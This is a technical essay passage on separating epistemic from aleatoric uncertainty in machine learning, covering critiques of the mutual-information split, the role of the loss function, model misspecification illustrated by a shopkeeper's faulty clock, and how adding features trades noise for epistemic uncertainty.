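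*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) describes how Sale and colleagues defend the old terms. They consider the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty sound once someone states what can change, such as the data, the measured features or the range of models. Alamri and colleagues agree that the terms can be meaningful, but want researchers to name the resource that would reduce the uncertainty. The two sides disagree largely about vocabulary, since both hold that whether uncertainty can be reduced depends on the setting.

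### Objections to the entropy split

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) criticise the entropy split on different grounds in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. They list properties that a measure of uncertainty should have and argue that the usual measures lack several of them.

The main example from Wimmer and colleagues compares two beliefs about a coin's chance of heads, θ. One is the uniform belief, which commonly represents complete ignorance. The other is the belief about coin B, which excludes every value except 0 and 1. The mutual information is only 0.28 bits for the uniform belief and 1 bit for coin B. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between the plausible values of θ rather than ignorance.

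They also object that mutual information changes when a belief moves without becoming wider. It is 0.039 bits for a uniform belief between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.043 bits for one between 0.45 and 0.85. (They print 0.08 for the second, which is too high.)

Another objection is to treating total uncertainty as the sum of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. A learner with no data should have the highest possible total and epistemic uncertainty. If both have the same maximum, the aleatoric part must be zero, even when the outcomes are noisy. Wimmer and colleagues suggest treating the difference between total and epistemic uncertainty as only a lower bound on the true noise.

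In experiments with ensembles of ten networks, the aleatoric estimate for small colour photographs started high and fell as the training set grew, although the noise in the data had not changed. Shrinking images to as little as 3 × 3 pixels made the ensembles' accuracy collapse, but their epistemic estimates stayed very low.

No measure of epistemic uncertainty can have all the listed properties, because some of them conflict. One is that epistemic uncertainty should rise when a belief spreads out without changing its mean. Another is that the uniform belief should have the most epistemic uncertainty. If we draw θ from the uniform belief, toss a coin with that chance of heads, and replace θ with 1 after a head or 0 after a tail, the mean stays the same and the uniform belief becomes the belief about coin B. By the first property, coin B should then have more epistemic uncertainty than the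 uniform belief, which contradicts the second.

Mutual information satisfies the requirement about spreading, although Wimmer and colleagues state that it does not. Spreading a belief around the same mean leaves the total entropy unchanged and lowers the expected entropy given θ, so the mutual information rises. Their counterexample changes the mean from 0.7 to 0.5, so it is not a spread around the same mean.

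Alamri and colleagues reply that such requirements are choices of loss function. Under squared error, epistemic uncertainty is the variance of θ, which does not change when the belief distribution shifts without changing shape. Under log loss, the same difference in θ matters more near 0 or 1, where a forecaster can incur a large loss by treating a rare event as impossible. Someone who wants a measure that does not depend on location should therefore use squared error.

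The comparison between the uniform belief and coin B also depends on the number of tosses. One toss of coin B provides 1 bit, which is all there is to learn about it. Under the uniform belief, seven tosses together provide 1.03 bits about θ, and the total keeps growing with more tosses. The uniform belief therefore leaves more to learn in the long run, as Wimmer and colleagues' intuition suggests, even though the next toss provides more information for coin B.

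### Certain and mistaken

Every calculation so far assumes that the truth is among the possibilities the model considers. Suppose the shopkeeper's clock adds five minutes to every delivery time without the shopkeeper knowing. The familiar courier takes 30 minutes on average, as the shopkeeper first believed. After 60 recorded deliveries averaging 35 minutes, the shopkeeper's estimate of the average is 34.7 minutes, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The true average is more than nine standard deviations below this estimate, and further deliveries make the shopkeeper more certain of the wrong value.

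If the model allowed for a clock error, and the shopkeeper's belief about that error had mean 0 and variance 9, unlimited deliveries would reveal only the sum of the courier's average and the clock error. The variance of the belief about the courier's average would fall from 4 to 4 × 9/(4 + 9) = 2.8 and stay there until the shopkeeper checked the clock. The better model therefore has mechanism-reducible uncertainty that the original model lacks. A low estimate of epistemic uncertainty may mean that the model has left out an important possibility, such as the clock error.

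A wrong model can also overestimate noise. Alamri and colleagues trained networks on a two-class problem with a curved boundary. With 20,000 examples, networks with only one or two hidden units were more uncertain than the true probabilities justified. This excess looked aleatoric because more data would not have removed it, but wider networks did. With only 200 examples, wide networks became overconfident, and in such cases more data can rightly make a model more uncertain.

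Researchers disagree about what to call the error from a model that is too simple. According to the ICLR blog post, some count it as aleatoric because more data would not remove it, while others count it as epistemic because a better model would. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) uses a third term, ontological uncertainty, for doubt about whether the model has the right variables and categories.

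No measure calculated from the model alone can rule out such an error. A model that gives an event a 30% chance when the true chance is 70% has the same entropy as the true distribution, 0.88 bits, but its average log loss is 1.37 bits. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore insist on testing forecasts against outside data, which for the shopkeeper means data from another clock.

### Noise relative to what the model includes

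A coin toss may not be irreducibly random. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict how it would land better than chance. The uncertainty is aleatoric only in a model that omits that state.

Suppose half of patients carry a genetic marker, and a drug works for 90% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers. A model without the marker gives every patient a 50% chance of responding, and after enough data it treats the full 1 bit of uncertainty about each patient's response as noise. Measuring the marker lowers the noise to 0.47 bits per patient. *JUCAL* (2026) describes measuring extra features as a practical way to reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

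However, *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) notes that a new feature can lower aleatoric uncertainty while raising epistemic uncertainty, because the same data now leave more combinations of feature values unobserved. Ten yes/no markers divide patients into 1,024 groups, so a study of 100 patients leaves at least 924 groups with no data. Unless the model can use results from one group to predict another, it has no basis for predicting outcomes in most of them.

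If a user asks a chatbot for the dose of a medicine without giving the patient's age, the right answer may be uncertain however much data the chatbot was trained on. That uncertainty is irreducible if the chatbot has to answer immediately, but if it can ask for the patient's age first, the user's reply may remove the uncertainty.
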